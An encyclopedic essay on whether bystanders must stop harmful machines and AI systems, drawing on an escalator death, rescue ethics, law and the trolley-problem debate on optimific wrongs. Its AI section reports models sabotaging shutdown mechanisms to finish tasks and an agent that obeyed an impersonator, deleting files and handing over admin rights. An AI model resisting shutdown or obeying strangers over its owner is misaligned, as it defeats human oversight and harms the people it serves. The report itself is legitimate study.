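# Duties of bystanders and third parties to stop a harmful AI system

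## A man caught in an escalator: what a bystander owes

Whether third parties must stop a harmful AI system is a question partly of moral philosophy and partly of law. It arises when an AI system is doing harm, or is about to, and someone who did not build it could stop it. *Stopping* a system means any act that ends or suspends its activity, from pressing a button to cutting off its network access. A *third party* is anyone except the system's developer and its victim, such as a passer-by within reach of a switch, the company whose servers run the system, a court or a government. A *bystander* is a third party who neither caused the danger nor is threatened by it. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that puts into use an AI system someone else built.

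Philosophers have long written about rescuing strangers, mostly without machines in mind. Lawmakers have taken up the subject only recently, and as an engineering problem. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure. But the Act contains no rule on who may press the button or on what evidence, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how legal systems have organised the halting of dangerous machines. Morally, it is unclear how much a victim can claim from the people she wants help from, who usually did nothing to endanger her. It is also unclear whether it matters that the danger comes from a machine, which has no duties and so cannot break any.

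### The death at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothes caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him on a parallel staircase for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button. At 5:21 an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stopped the escalator. By then McCluskey had no pulse, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). He died ten days later.

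The published accounts disagree about whether anyone called the emergency services before the MBTA's employee arrived. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before a passer-by called the emergency number, roughly eighteen minutes after the fall, and that this call brought the MBTA's staff. Infobae, relying on records that the television station NBC Boston had reviewed, reported that nobody had yet contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived. If the first version is right, one of the people on the stairs did help, though very late and not in the quickest way.

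The quickest way to stop the escalator was to press a red button. After the death, the MBTA said in a statement, reproduced in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the STOP button at its top or bottom, and should then call 911.

Perez takes the escalator as the base case for thinking about how people stop machines, including AI systems, although an escalator is not an AI system. It follows no instructions, pursues no goal, and could not have noticed McCluskey. Perez chooses it because the danger is easy to recognize and the remedy is easy to use. Anyone nearby can see the hazard without special training, the button is labeled, everyone present has authority to press it, and pressing it ordinarily makes people safer. If bystanders owe anything to a stranger caught in a machine, they ought to owe it here, and a bystander who had no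 duty at Davis could hardly have one where the danger is obscure and the switch belongs to somebody else.

The button is not completely safe, though, because an emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders forward. For ordinary halts, engineers use a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually. For a time, Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator buttons, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. So even here a bystander can make a *mistaken stop*, by stopping a machine that was not dangerous or by doing more harm than the stop prevents.

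### Required, permitted, forbidden

Moral philosophers sort acts into the required, the forbidden and the merely permitted, which a person may do or leave undone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). For consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, almost no acts are merely permitted, because morality requires whichever available act has the best outcome. Critics object that this leaves no room for generosity, for doing more than one has to. Deontologists, who hold that some choices are right or wrong whatever their outcomes, do leave room for it, and much of the argument about rescue concerns whether saving a stranger is a duty or an act of generosity.

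Whether it is wrong to press an escalator's STOP button depends on the circumstances. Pressing it for fun is morally forbidden because someone may fall. In London it is also legally forbidden, since the byelaws that Perez cites make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to stop an escalator when there is no emergency. When a man is being strangled at the bottom, nobody disputes that pressing the button is permitted. The riders' conduct raises the question of whether it is also required.

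Even in the emergency, the risk of throwing someone forward is a reason against pressing the button, but it is much weaker than the reason in favour. Philosophers say that the stronger reason outweighs the weaker. Unlike a mistaken reason, an outweighed one still counts and can affect what someone should do afterwards. A rider who presses the button to save a man's life and causes another passenger to sprain a wrist has not acted wrongly, but she has reason to stay and help the passenger up.

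Most people also feel a difference between the riders and someone who had pushed McCluskey onto the steps. This is the distinction between *doing* harm and *allowing* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who kills a baby by holding its head under water, and another who fails to save a baby by walking on after seeing it face down in a puddle. On the version of deontology that gives most weight to what a person causes, the strictest duties are not to do things like drowning the baby. An onlooker may also have a duty to lift the baby out of the puddle, but that duty is less strict unless the onlooker has some special relationship to the child. A consequentialist denies that the distinction matters in itself, since the baby dies either way.

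The riders all allowed harm rather than doing it. The MBTA's position is harder to defend, because it had installed and started the escalator and kept it running. Its role was roughly that of a deployer using an AI system bought from someone else. An operator whose own machine is strangling a passenger is more than an onlooker, even if it never meant the harm and the machine had no technical fault, as the MBTA reported after an inspection.

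Saying that McCluskey had a *claim* that a rider press the button goes further than saying she ought to have pressed it. It means that she owed it to him to press it, and that she wronged him in particular by walking on. Every claim is paired with a duty owed to the person who holds it. One can usually tell whether there is a claim by asking who would be entitled to complain afterwards, or who could have released the other person from the duty beforehand. If someone promises to feed a neighbour's cat and forgets, the neighbour has a complaint that other people in the street do not have, even if they care about the cat.

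### The drowning child

The standard argument for a duty to save strangers comes from Singer (1972), in *Famine, affluence, and morality*. Singer was writing about famine in Bengal, and he wanted to show that people in rich countries do wrong when they spend money on trivia instead of sending it there. He imagines a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. The man ought to wade in and pull the child out. He will get his clothes muddy, but nobody thinks that excuses him from helping, and it makes no difference that he has never met the child and did not push it in.

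Singer drew a general principle from the pond case, in a stronger and a weaker version. Under the stronger version, set out in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a person must prevent something bad whenever he can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Under the weaker version, he must prevent something *very* bad whenever he can do so without giving up anything morally significant. The stronger version is very demanding, because most of what people own matters less than a stranger's life. Singer thought that even the weaker version, which looks modest, would change how people in rich countries live if it were applied consistently.

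Many philosophers who accept the verdict about the pond reject the conclusion about the famine. The duty they accept is usually called the *duty of rescue*. It applies only if the harm is serious, the bystander can avert it, she knows of it or has enough evidence that she ought to find out, and the burden on her is reasonable. None of these conditions concerns how the danger arose, so the duty is the same whether the child slipped, someone threw it in, or a machine knocked it over.

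Two of these conditions are clearly met at Davis. Strangulation is as serious as harm gets, and pressing a button takes a few seconds on the way to a train. Singer's two principles therefore agree about the case, but they can disagree when the rescuer would be at risk. *Teen's Third Rail Death Comes As MBTA Moves Ahead* (MilNeil, 2026) reports that on 29 August 2026, at Forest Hills, another MBTA station, a teenager named Frankey Wright Jr. tried to get his companion off the tracks, fell onto the electrified third rail and died. A risk of electrocution is morally significant by anybody's standard, so on the weaker principle he had no duty to go onto the tracks. On the stronger principle, the answer depends on probabilities that nobody on a platform knows, because a small chance of one's own death may not be comparable to the near-certain death of someone else. Most people would say that he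 did more than anyone could have asked of him, and a theory of rescue that called his act a plain duty would be wrong about how much a rescuer must risk.

Ability and knowledge are harder to judge, and at Davis ability depended partly on knowledge. Every rider was physically able to press a stop button, but a person who doesn't know that escalators have them, or believes that only staff may touch them, is able to help only in a limited sense. The Washington authority's old policy of keeping its buttons obscure avoided prank stops, but it also deprived riders of the knowledge they needed to have a duty to press. Someone who keeps others from knowing how to help takes on more of the duty to help.

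It is also uncertain what the riders believed they saw. The two who pulled at McCluskey had plainly grasped that he needed help, but someone coming down the stairs at five in the morning might have thought a man lying still was drunk or asleep. That mistake would not fully excuse her, since a second look would have taken almost no effort and would have shown the shirt round his neck. The condition covers what a bystander ought to find out as well as what she knows. How hard she must look is a matter of degree, and the video does not settle whether each person in it looked hard enough.

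Five months later, on 31 July 2026 by the date in Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026), a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing stuck in the machinery. The Boston station WHDH (2026) reported that the person ahead of her hit the emergency stop and that she injured her hand. Between the two accidents, the MBTA had run a campaign telling riders about the buttons. Perez, who puts the delay in July at about two minutes, presents this campaign as the opposite of Washington's approach. But comparing the two accidents can't show whether the campaign helped, because the July rescuer was on the escalator with the victim when she fell, while the February riders were on the stairs and came upon a man who had already fallen.

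### Whether he had a claim on each of them

If a rider met all the conditions, she did wrong by walking on, but that alone does not show that she wronged McCluskey. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a well-known reason to doubt it. In her 1971 article on abortion, she imagined herself dying of a fever that only the touch of Henry Fonda's hand on her brow would cure. She has no right that he fly across the country to provide it. Thomson thought that if he only had to walk across the room, he ought to do it and refusing would be indecent, but she would still have no right to his touch. She argued that rights do not fade as they become harder for other people to respect, so she could not gain a right to his touch just because he was nearby.

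It is a good argument, and the button at Davis is nearly as close to her case as real life comes. But a claim can include a limit on the rescuer's burden from the start. On this view, everyone has a claim against everyone else to be rescued *when the burden on the rescuer is reasonable*. That claim doesn't weaken when Fonda is in California. It requires nothing of him there because its condition isn't met. Whether this account is right depends on whether an abandoned person's complaint is more like that of someone cheated of a thing that was hers, or the disappointment of someone who hoped for kindness. McCluskey's mother, Mary Flaherty, told NBC Boston that nobody had stopped or helped him, and that he would be alive if someone had taken a minute. That is hard to hear as mere disappointment, though it is evidence of how people feel about such cases and doesn't prove a theory of rights.

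A more radical objection is that we owe strangers nothing except not to harm them. On this view, helping would have been generous, but the riders did nothing wrong by failing to help. Its defenders accept that a man who walks past the drowning child in Singer's pond to keep his shoes clean has done nothing wrong either. Few people can believe that, and helping Davis would have required less sacrifice than rescuing the child.

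If the man at Davis had a claim to help, he held it against each of a dozen people, even though he needed only one of them to press the button. Each owed it to him to press it *unless someone had already done so*, so the first rider's failure did not reduce the duty of the second or of anyone after. Singer, discussing his pond example, thought it absurd to suggest that a passer-by is less obliged to save the child because other people are standing there doing nothing. How to divide a rescue that takes several people is a separate and harder problem, which did not arise at Davis because one person could have pressed the button.

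### What the law asks of strangers

The common law, the judge-made rules that the United States inherited from England, differs from Singer's view. Under it, a stranger has no general duty to rescue anyone, however easy the rescue. A New Hampshire court stated the rule in nearly its starkest form in the late 1890s, in *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing*, a case about a small boy who wandered into a textile mill and had his hand crushed by a machine. The judge wrote that a man who watches a train bear down on an infant he could easily lift from the track may be a moral monster, but he owes no damages. By that standard, none of the riders at Davis broke the law by walking on.

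The exceptions matter more than the rule for anyone thinking about machines. A person who created the danger, even innocently, generally has to take reasonable steps to end it. A person who begins a rescue must carry it out with care and may not leave the victim worse off than before. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey and left come closest to this exception, but it doesn't cover them if the pulling left him no worse off. Certain relationships also carry a duty to help, which parents owe to their children and carriers to their passengers. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant whom NBC Boston interviewed and Infobae quoted, said that the MBTA had failed in its duty as a "common carrier", a legal status that obliges a transport company to take the greatest possible care of its passengers. He added that anyone at the company who learned of the accident should have acted at once. The inspector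 on duty had started at 4:45 and was working through the tasks for opening the station, so the case against the MBTA may depend on what its staff knew or should have known, much as the moral case against the riders does.

Some legislatures have departed from the common law. Vermont's 1967 statute requires a person who knows that someone is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance if he can do so without endangering himself or neglecting important duties to others, unless other people are already helping. The maximum fine is 100 dollars. German law sets a heavier penalty. Under section 323c of the criminal code, a person who fails to help in an accident or common danger, when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of him, faces up to a year in prison or a fine, and so does anyone who obstructs a rescuer.

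Both statutes include the philosophers' conditions, even the one that helping must not burden the rescuer unreasonably. A rider who understood what she was seeing and went on to her train would have committed an offence in Stuttgart but not in Somerville. The usual defence of the common-law rule is practical, because a court would have to decide which of a dozen passers-by to hold liable for one omission and find out what each of them had noticed at five in the morning. Another defence is that the state should stop people from harming one another but, for the sake of liberty, should not force them to be decent. At most, these arguments show that courts should not enforce what the riders owed McCluskey, not that they owed him nothing.

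American and English law allow a bystander to rescue the man but don't require it. London's byelaws make an exception for emergencies, and the law also has a more general defence, called necessity, for someone who breaks a rule to prevent a much greater harm.

### Whether people step in

Psychologists have studied behaviour like the riders' since the 1960s and call it the *bystander effect*. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed they alone could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut out. The figure fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané called this a diffusion of responsibility,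 because each listener could suppose that someone else was getting help.

These figures describe what one person does, but a victim cares whether *anyone* comes, and the chance of that can rise even as each person becomes less likely to help. If five real listeners had each independently had a 31 per cent chance of going for help, the chance that at least one went would have been 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, nearly the same as with a single listener. It could have been much lower if the listeners had influenced one another. In a companion experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke into a waiting room. Three-quarters of the students who sat there alone reported it, but when three sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. These students could see one another, and each seems to have read the calm of the other two as a sign that nothing was wrong.

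In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten. This is substantial evidence against the popular belief that city crowds look away. PsyPost's report on the study noted some limits. The definition of intervening was broad and included acts such as a calming touch. The cameras covered districts full of bars and clubs, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The correlational design also cannot show what causes people to step in.

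The most serious limit for Davis is that the footage shows quarrels, which clearly signal that someone should intervene. According to a university release carried by Medical Xpress (2019), the researchers suggested that the rate of helping depends less on how dangerous a situation looks than on whether there is such a signal. A man lying still at the foot of an escalator gives a poor one, and it gets weaker the longer people go by. Two riders did touch him, which didn't help him but might well have put the case among the nine in ten under a definition as broad as the conflict study's. He needed one person to press the button, and a measure of whether people do *something* doesn't distinguish that from other responses.

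If the bystander had a duty to help, none of this removes it, but it does affect how much she is to blame. If other people's indifference misled her about what she was seeing, she has an *excuse*, which lessens her fault without making the omission right. A *justification* would make it right, for instance if she was running to pull a child out of a fire upstairs.

### What changes with an AI system

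Davis is a simple case mostly because it involves an escalator. Perez is concerned mainly with agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement and have direct access to tools such as code, files and outside services. Each condition of the duty of rescue is harder to meet with such a system, and the reasons differ for each.

In one of Perez's scenarios, an ordinary assistant program drifts beyond its task one sensible-looking step at a time. No single step would justify stopping it, and the harm appears only from the steps taken together. A bystander who sees one of those steps is worse placed to recognize the harm than the rider on the escalator, because a second look would not help her.

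A bystander may also be unable to stop the system, since there may be no button. In another of Perez's scenarios, a system that controls a household oven lets it overheat, and the only person at home is a child who has no account and doesn't know how the system works. The child can see the danger but can't stop it. In other cases, the developer, the deployer and the company that provides the computers can each halt only part of the system, and the rest may keep running. In laboratory experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez reviews, several leading models of 2025 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, some in up to 97 per cent of runs. Perez cautions that such tests are stylised and that nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, resisting shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 per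 cent.

Letting anyone stop an escalator leads to a few prank stops, but giving everyone that authority over an AI system can let a stranger take control of it. In one documented incident, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleting its files and giving him its administrative privileges in the process. Someone therefore has to restrict who may stop such a system, and a well-meaning bystander who sees the problem may then be forbidden to do what she would otherwise be required to do.

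The cost condition also applies differently to more complicated systems. Pressing the button at Davis would have taken the rider seconds, and everyone else would have had a short walk down a stationary staircase. Perez compares more complicated systems to a chemical plant, where abruptly cutting the power can cause the explosion the operator wanted to prevent. If an AI system is balancing a power grid or managing a hospital's drug supply, the burden of stopping it falls mainly on people who are not in the room, and the rescuer cannot accept it on their behalf as she can decide to muddy her own clothes.

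We can also safely assume that nobody at Davis was better off because the escalator kept running. If it had been keeping someone else alive while it strangled McCluskey, a rider with her hand on the stop button would have had to consider that person's life too.

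## A man about to be pushed off a bridge: must a wrong with a good result be prevented?

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone is about to push a man off a bridge into its path, which would kill him but stop the trolley and save the five. A bystander can prevent this by offering the would-be pusher a drink that will put him to sleep and make him forget the whole thing. Offering the drink would require no sacrifice from her, break no moral rule, and harm nobody except the five people, who would then die. Segev (2016), in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, asks whether she should offer it.

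Most people say that the push is wrong and that a bystander should prevent it. But if she saves the man on the bridge, five other people die, whereas a rider at Davis station could have saved McCluskey without harm to anyone else. So she can't justify stopping the push by pointing to the result.

Philosophers call the push an *optimific wrong*, an act that is wrong even though it has the best available outcome. Anyone who believes in such wrongs believes in *constraints*, moral rules against kinds of act, such as killing, that hold even when breaking them would have a better result. Consequentialists reject constraints. They think pushing the man is right, at least if it has no other significant effects, so they see no wrong to prevent. In Segev's other main example, someone kills a person and transplants his organs into five people who would otherwise die.

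### The puzzle

Deontologists have difficulty explaining why the bystander should offer the drink. The constraint forbids the pusher from pushing, but it doesn't obviously apply to the bystander, who isn't going to push anybody. If she keeps the drink to herself, she allows a death. On the usual view, though, constraints forbid doing harm, intending it, or using people, and she need not be doing any of these.

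The bystander has a strong reason to hold back, since five people will live if she does. Most deontologists think that a person should bring about the better outcome when she can do so without sacrificing anything herself or breaking a constraint. Holding back meets both conditions. So, as Segev points out, the standard theories seem to imply that offering the drink is wrong, which is the opposite of what nearly everyone believes.

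Ordinary wrongs don't raise this puzzle. If someone is about to kill a stranger for fun, the reason not to is that the stranger will lose his life, and that is equally a reason for everyone else to stop it. The man on the bridge will lose his life too, and Segev grants that this gives the bystander some reason to save him. But the push would save five people, which gives her five reasons of the same kind to allow it. The bystander needs a reason to stop the push because of the kind of act it is, strong enough to outweigh a net loss of four lives.

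Deontologists face a related and better-known problem, usually called the paradox of deontology. They hold that nobody may kill one person even to prevent five other killings, and critics ask why anyone who thinks killing so terrible should refuse to reduce the number of killings. Segev notes two possible replies. The first is that other people's killings give me no reason to prevent them beyond the harm they do. The second is that they do give me such a reason, but the reason against killing someone myself, now, is stronger. On the first reply, the bystander has no special reason to stop the push.

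### Doing, intending and using

The simplest explanation of why the push is wrong is that it *does* harm. This also explains why the transplant is wrong. But turning a runaway trolley away from five people onto a sidetrack where it will kill one does harm too, and most people think that is permissible. The explanation also doesn't apply to the bystander, because although helping the pusher over to the railing might count as doing harm, keeping a drink in her bag doesn't.

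Another explanation is based on the pusher's intention. He needs the man's body in front of the trolley, so he intends the harm as a means, whereas a person who turns the trolley onto the sidetrack only foresees the death there. This explanation has trouble with a case in which the sidetrack loops back to the main line and only the body of the person on it stops the trolley. Turning the trolley then relies on a death as a means, but many people still think it is permissible.

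What the account requires of the bystander depends on which harms the constraint covers. If it covers only harm that a person intentionally *does*, which Segev takes to be the more common reading, she hasn't broken it. If it also covers harm that a person intentionally *allows*, whether she breaks it depends on her motive. A bystander who holds back so that the five will live intends the man's death as a means and so acts wrongly, but one who holds back out of laziness, caring about none of the six, doesn't intend his death. Segev finds it odd for a theory to imply that the benevolent bystander acts wrongly and the callous one doesn't, and he doubts that anyone's sense that she should offer the drink depends on her motives.

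The wider reading isn't absurd, though. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a doctor who leaves a patient untreated to learn about the disease, and so saves five others. Leaving the patient untreated still seems wrong, even though the doctor only allows harm.

Finally, one might say that the pusher *uses* the man, treating his body as equipment without his consent. If using a person requires a positive act, the bystander does not use him by standing still. If leaving him to his fate when that fate is useful also counts as using him, then she does use him, and this account implies the popular verdict. But it also implies the same verdict in another case, where hardly anyone accepts it as readily.

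### A man already on the tracks

In the case Segev calls Tracks, a man whom nobody pushed is already on the line in front of the trolley, and his body will stop it before it reaches five people further along. A bystander can pull him clear, but then the five will die. Segev thinks there is no clear intuition in favour of saving him, or at least none as confident as the intuition about the push.

He also thinks that it makes no difference how the man got onto the tracks. Suppose a wrongdoer pushed the man off a bridge a minute ago. Nobody can prevent that push now, so the case looks the same as if he had tripped. Now suppose the bystander can save him but can't tell whether the push has just finished or is still going on. If she had to prevent a push but could leave a man who was already on the tracks, she would urgently need to find out which it was, and it isn't obvious that she does.

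Mogensen (2016), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, builds an argument on this comparison. It can be set out in five steps:

1. In Tracks, the bystander need not pull the man clear.
2. The man on the bridge faces the same harm, the same number of people stand to gain from it, and in both cases a bystander who holds back allows the harm rather than doing it.
3. So if she must prevent the push, there has to be some reason to prevent it beyond the reasons for sparing its victim harm.
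4. There is no such further reason.
5. So she need not prevent the push.

This conclusion is weaker than the one that Segev's standard theories seem to support. They appear to forbid the bystander to offer the drink, whereas Mogensen argues only that she may let the push happen. He acknowledges that people ordinarily think otherwise and that he is drawn to the opposite view himself. But his argument requires an intuition about Tracks, where people are much less sure of their judgments, rather than one about the bridge. It also requires good grounds for rejecting the further reason in the fourth step.

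According to the *Wrong-Preventing Principle*, the wrongness of any wrong act gives others some reason to prevent it, in addition to their reasons to protect its victim. Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to value preventing wrong acts in this way.

### Does wrongness itself call for prevention?

Several of Segev's cases seem to count against the principle that an act's wrongness is a reason to stop it, even though the principle sounds like a truism in the abstract. He does not treat any of these cases as decisive.

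A bystander may have some faint reason to prevent a lie that will do no harm and no good, or a broken promise that will make no difference to anyone. But few people would accept even a modest injury to a third person to prevent a harmless lie. Or suppose that a driver turns the trolley onto the sidetrack, saving five, because he hates the person standing there and wants him dead. Some philosophers think that his motive makes the act wrong. Even so, a bystander who stopped him would be letting five people die because of the driver's bad character. Alec Walen holds that we should generally not encourage wrong acts, but that this presumption gives way when only the agent's intention makes the act wrong. Victor Tadros thinks that there would be a weak reason to replace the hateful driver with a better-motivated one.

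A defender of the principle can narrow its scope. Harmless lies and bad motives are doubtful examples of wrongdoing, so she might say that only grave wrongs against a victim call for prevention in their own right. Those wrongs would still include the push and the transplant.

Another of Segev's comparisons also counts against the narrower principle. Suppose that the bystander can either stop an attacker from cutting off someone's arm, or save a different person from an accident in which he will lose an arm and a finger. It seems that she should prevent the accident, even though the attack is a grave wrong against its victim. If the attack's wrongness is a separate reason to step in, it is apparently a weaker reason than saving a finger. On the bridge, that same reason would have to outweigh four lives. Perhaps moral reasons don't add up in this way, and wrongness counts for more in some settings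 than in others. But then the defender has to say why it counts for so much on the bridge, without appealing to the intuition that the principle was supposed to explain.

When the harms are equal, some people prefer to stop the attacker. Segev suspects that they are thinking of side effects, because crime frightens people in a way that accidents don't. That would be a reason to prevent crimes, but not one that comes from their wrongness.

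Experiments on animals are a less artificial test. A person can believe that some painful experiments wrong the animals even though the resulting medicines prevent more suffering than the experiments cause. Many people who believe this would hesitate to say that they must stop such an experiment if they could do so safely and unnoticed, which seems to support Mogensen's view. But their hesitation may show only that they doubt whether animals have rights as strong as a person's. Someone who was sure that the animals had the same right not to be used as the man on the bridge might well feel that she had to stop the experiment.

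How the bystander prevents the wrong also seems to matter. Segev finds that people see more reason to talk the pusher out of it than to make it physically impossible, and more reason to persuade him that pushing is wrong than to threaten him with prison. This suggests that the reason to step in might concern the pusher, who will have killed someone unless the bystander stops him. One could say she does him a service by keeping his moral record clean. Sinclair (2016), in *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, mentions Iason Gabriel's similar suggestion that wrongdoers do themselves moral harm.

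Segev doubts that concern for a wrongdoer's moral record explains why a bystander should stop him. People want the push prevented even if somebody has coerced the pusher, in which case it would hardly count against him. And a woman who offers a would-be killer a drink that puts him to sleep saves his victim but does little for him, since falling asleep does not make him a better man.

### What the man can claim, and what the five can

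A more natural explanation is that the man on the bridge has a right not to be pushed, and perhaps also a claim on others to stop it. Segev thinks this redescribes the puzzle without solving it. The man may certainly fight back, even though five people will die if he succeeds. But that may be because nobody can be expected to give up his own life. The bystander's life isn't in danger, so that explanation doesn't permit her to intervene.

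He is right that the victim's permission to defend himself doesn't automatically pass to a stranger. But the duty of rescue gives the man a claim on her that doesn't depend on self-defence. He is facing death, she knows it, and the drink is no sacrifice for her. On the account that best fitted the escalator at Davis, that is enough. But the five seem to have the same claim, and she can't help both him and them.

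In *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs*, Ferzan (2018) asks whether they do have the same claim in Tracks. She argues that the five are not entitled to have the man serve as their shield. If he is asleep on the line and wakes up, he is permitted to walk away. Since the five have no right to his body, others may also wake him or move him. She uses the same reasoning against those who think it wrong to stop the push.

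Removing a barrier that would have saved someone can be a way of killing them, but it matters whose barrier it is. If a falling child is about to land on a mattress that belongs to the child's family, taking it away looks like killing, not just failing to save. Pulling the man clear also removes a barrier that would have saved five people, so an obvious objection is that it kills them. But his body is his own, so moving it takes nothing that belonged to the five. Fiona Woollard defends a similar view, and Sinclair cites her as the only author he knows who directly addresses this type of case.

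Ferzan's argument, if it works, defeats the claim that the bystander is forbidden to offer the drink, but it doesn't show that she must offer it. The five may badly need the man's body even if they have no right to it, and a bystander might think their need entitles her not to intervene. So Mogensen could accept everything Ferzan says about entitlement and still keep his conclusion.

### Holding back because the man is useful

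Sinclair agrees with Mogensen that people do not, in general, do wrong by failing to prevent wrongs that produce the best outcome. Nobody is obliged to fight every injustice, and he thinks it would be strange for the duty to fight injustice to give priority to those with good results. But he denies that a bystander in a case like the bridge may hold back *on the ground that* the outcome will be better.

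Sinclair's reason draws on the accounts of intention. A bystander who keeps the drink to herself so that the man's body will stop the trolley has made him part of her plan, much as the pusher has. Thomas Nagel objected to aiming at something evil, and Quinn to making a person's involvement serve one's purposes when it harms him. Sinclair thinks such ideas apply even to a bystander who never touches anyone.

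This challenges the first step of Mogensen's argument, because the same reasoning applies in Tracks. A bystander who leaves the man on the line because he is a useful obstacle also makes his death part of her plan, and Sinclair suggests she would be wrong to leave him there. Sinclair also argues that readers who disagree about Tracks can consistently require her to act on the bridge but not on the tracks, because letting the push go ahead means endorsing or acquiescing in harm that another person wrongfully inflicts. This brings back a version of the Wrong-Preventing Principle, based on the bystander's stance towards the wrong rather than on counting each prevented wrong as an extra good.

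This may not fully answer Mogensen, who asks what the bystander may do, because Sinclair mostly addresses which reasons she may not act on. If she ignores the man because she is late for a train, his objection doesn't apply to her, and Segev's complaint about the benevolent and the callous bystander applies again.

I think the duty of rescue can close much of this gap, although this goes beyond what Sinclair claims. The bystander can save the man without sacrifice, so she must do so unless something justifies holding back. Being late for a train doesn't justify it. Saving the five could, but if Sinclair is right, she may not hold back for their sake when they can be saved only through the man's death, so nothing justifies holding back. The callous bystander does wrong for the same reason as a rider at Davis who understood what she saw and walked on, and the benevolent one does wrong because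 she held back for a reason she wasn't permitted to act on.

The combined argument requires a bystander to pull a man off the tracks even if he got there by accident, letting five people die who would otherwise have lived. Someone who finds that intolerable will side with Mogensen. Someone who is surer about the bridge than about Tracks can instead reason from the bridge case to the conclusion that the man must be pulled clear. Segev's survey gives some support to this view, since he finds the intuition about the bridge robust and the one about Tracks tentative. But a tentative intuition is weak support for a duty that would result in four more deaths.

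A more recent proposal tries to get the right answer by changing the account of what constraints are. Lohmar (2025), in *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*, imagines that a bystander can stop the transplant killing just by letting the killer see her. He wants a theory on which she ought to do so, but ought *not* to prevent a wrong by committing the same kind of wrong herself. He argues that this second requirement rules out simply adding a duty to prevent immoral acts. Such a duty would count in favour of killing one person to prevent five killings, and the deontologist would have to find some way to keep it from outweighing the duty not to kill.

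Lohmar suggests treating constraints as *defeaters*. The constraint against pushing the man adds no reason of its own but weakens the reason that the five lives provide. On the usual view, by contrast, the five lives are a strong reason to push, and the constraint is an even stronger reason not to. Lohmar's view leaves the pusher with the ordinary reason not to let a man die. If the constraint also weakens the reason to save the five for the bystander, she too has an ordinary reason to save the man, and no reason strong enough to outweigh it.

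This neatly avoids the extravagant reason that the Wrong-Preventing Principle needed. But it depends on that "if", because the bystander isn't breaking the constraint, so the defeater has to apply to benefits that come from anyone's wrong. The bystander might then have to pull clear a man who was pushed onto the tracks a minute ago, but could leave a man who tripped. Segev found no reason to distinguish the two. And once the pushed man is dead, it clearly matters a great deal whether the five survive, so their lives can't stay discounted just because a wrong saved them.

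### What an onlooker should hope for

The same problem arises for someone who can't intervene. In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines reading in a newspaper headline that the bridge case has happened in real life. Before reading the rest of the story, what should one hope happened?

This bears on the bystander's duty because it would be strange to owe it to a man to prevent something that one rightly hopes will happen. Chappell (2021), in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, illustrates the point with two deontologists. Ard stands near the bridge and shouts at the pusher to push. When the pusher tells him to do it himself, Ard says that he mustn't, since killing is wrong. He agrees that it would be wrong for the pusher too, but says that isn't his concern. Anders screams in horror and might tackle the pusher to the ground. Chappell, a consequentialist,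 thinks both are misguided but finds Anders more principled.

Kieran Setiya defends an attitude like Anders's in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018). He argues that when it would be wrong to harm one person for the benefit of others, one should generally not want anybody else to do it either. If so, the usual way of dividing moral theories is mistaken. Setiya defines consequentialism as the view that people should choose whichever available outcome they ought to prefer, and that what they ought to prefer doesn't depend on who they are. If everyone ought to prefer that nobody push the man, a consequentialist in this sense won't push him. Chappell (2017), in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction*, objects that this definition is both too strong and too weak. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that Setiya's view fails to capture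 some features of constraints.

In *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, Chappell (2017) objects to Setiya that the more good a wrongful killing does, the worse it would have to be. Suppose that killing one person to prevent five ordinary killings is worse than those five killings. By the same reasoning, killing one person to prevent five of these preventive killings must be worse than all five of them, and so worse than twenty-five ordinary killings.

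Setiya's explanation of why the wrongful killing makes things worse is that, once five people can be saved only by a wrongful killing, "the damage has been done". Killing a sixth person then adds a further evil. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), Chappell argues that this undervalues the five. He compares four outcomes, in all of which five murderers are each about to kill someone:

- **Five Killings:** nobody intervenes, and the five die.
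- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** someone kills a sixth person, and this saves the five.
- **Failed Prevention:** someone kills a sixth person in order to save the five, but they die anyway.
- **Six Killings:** someone kills a sixth person for no good reason, and the five die too.

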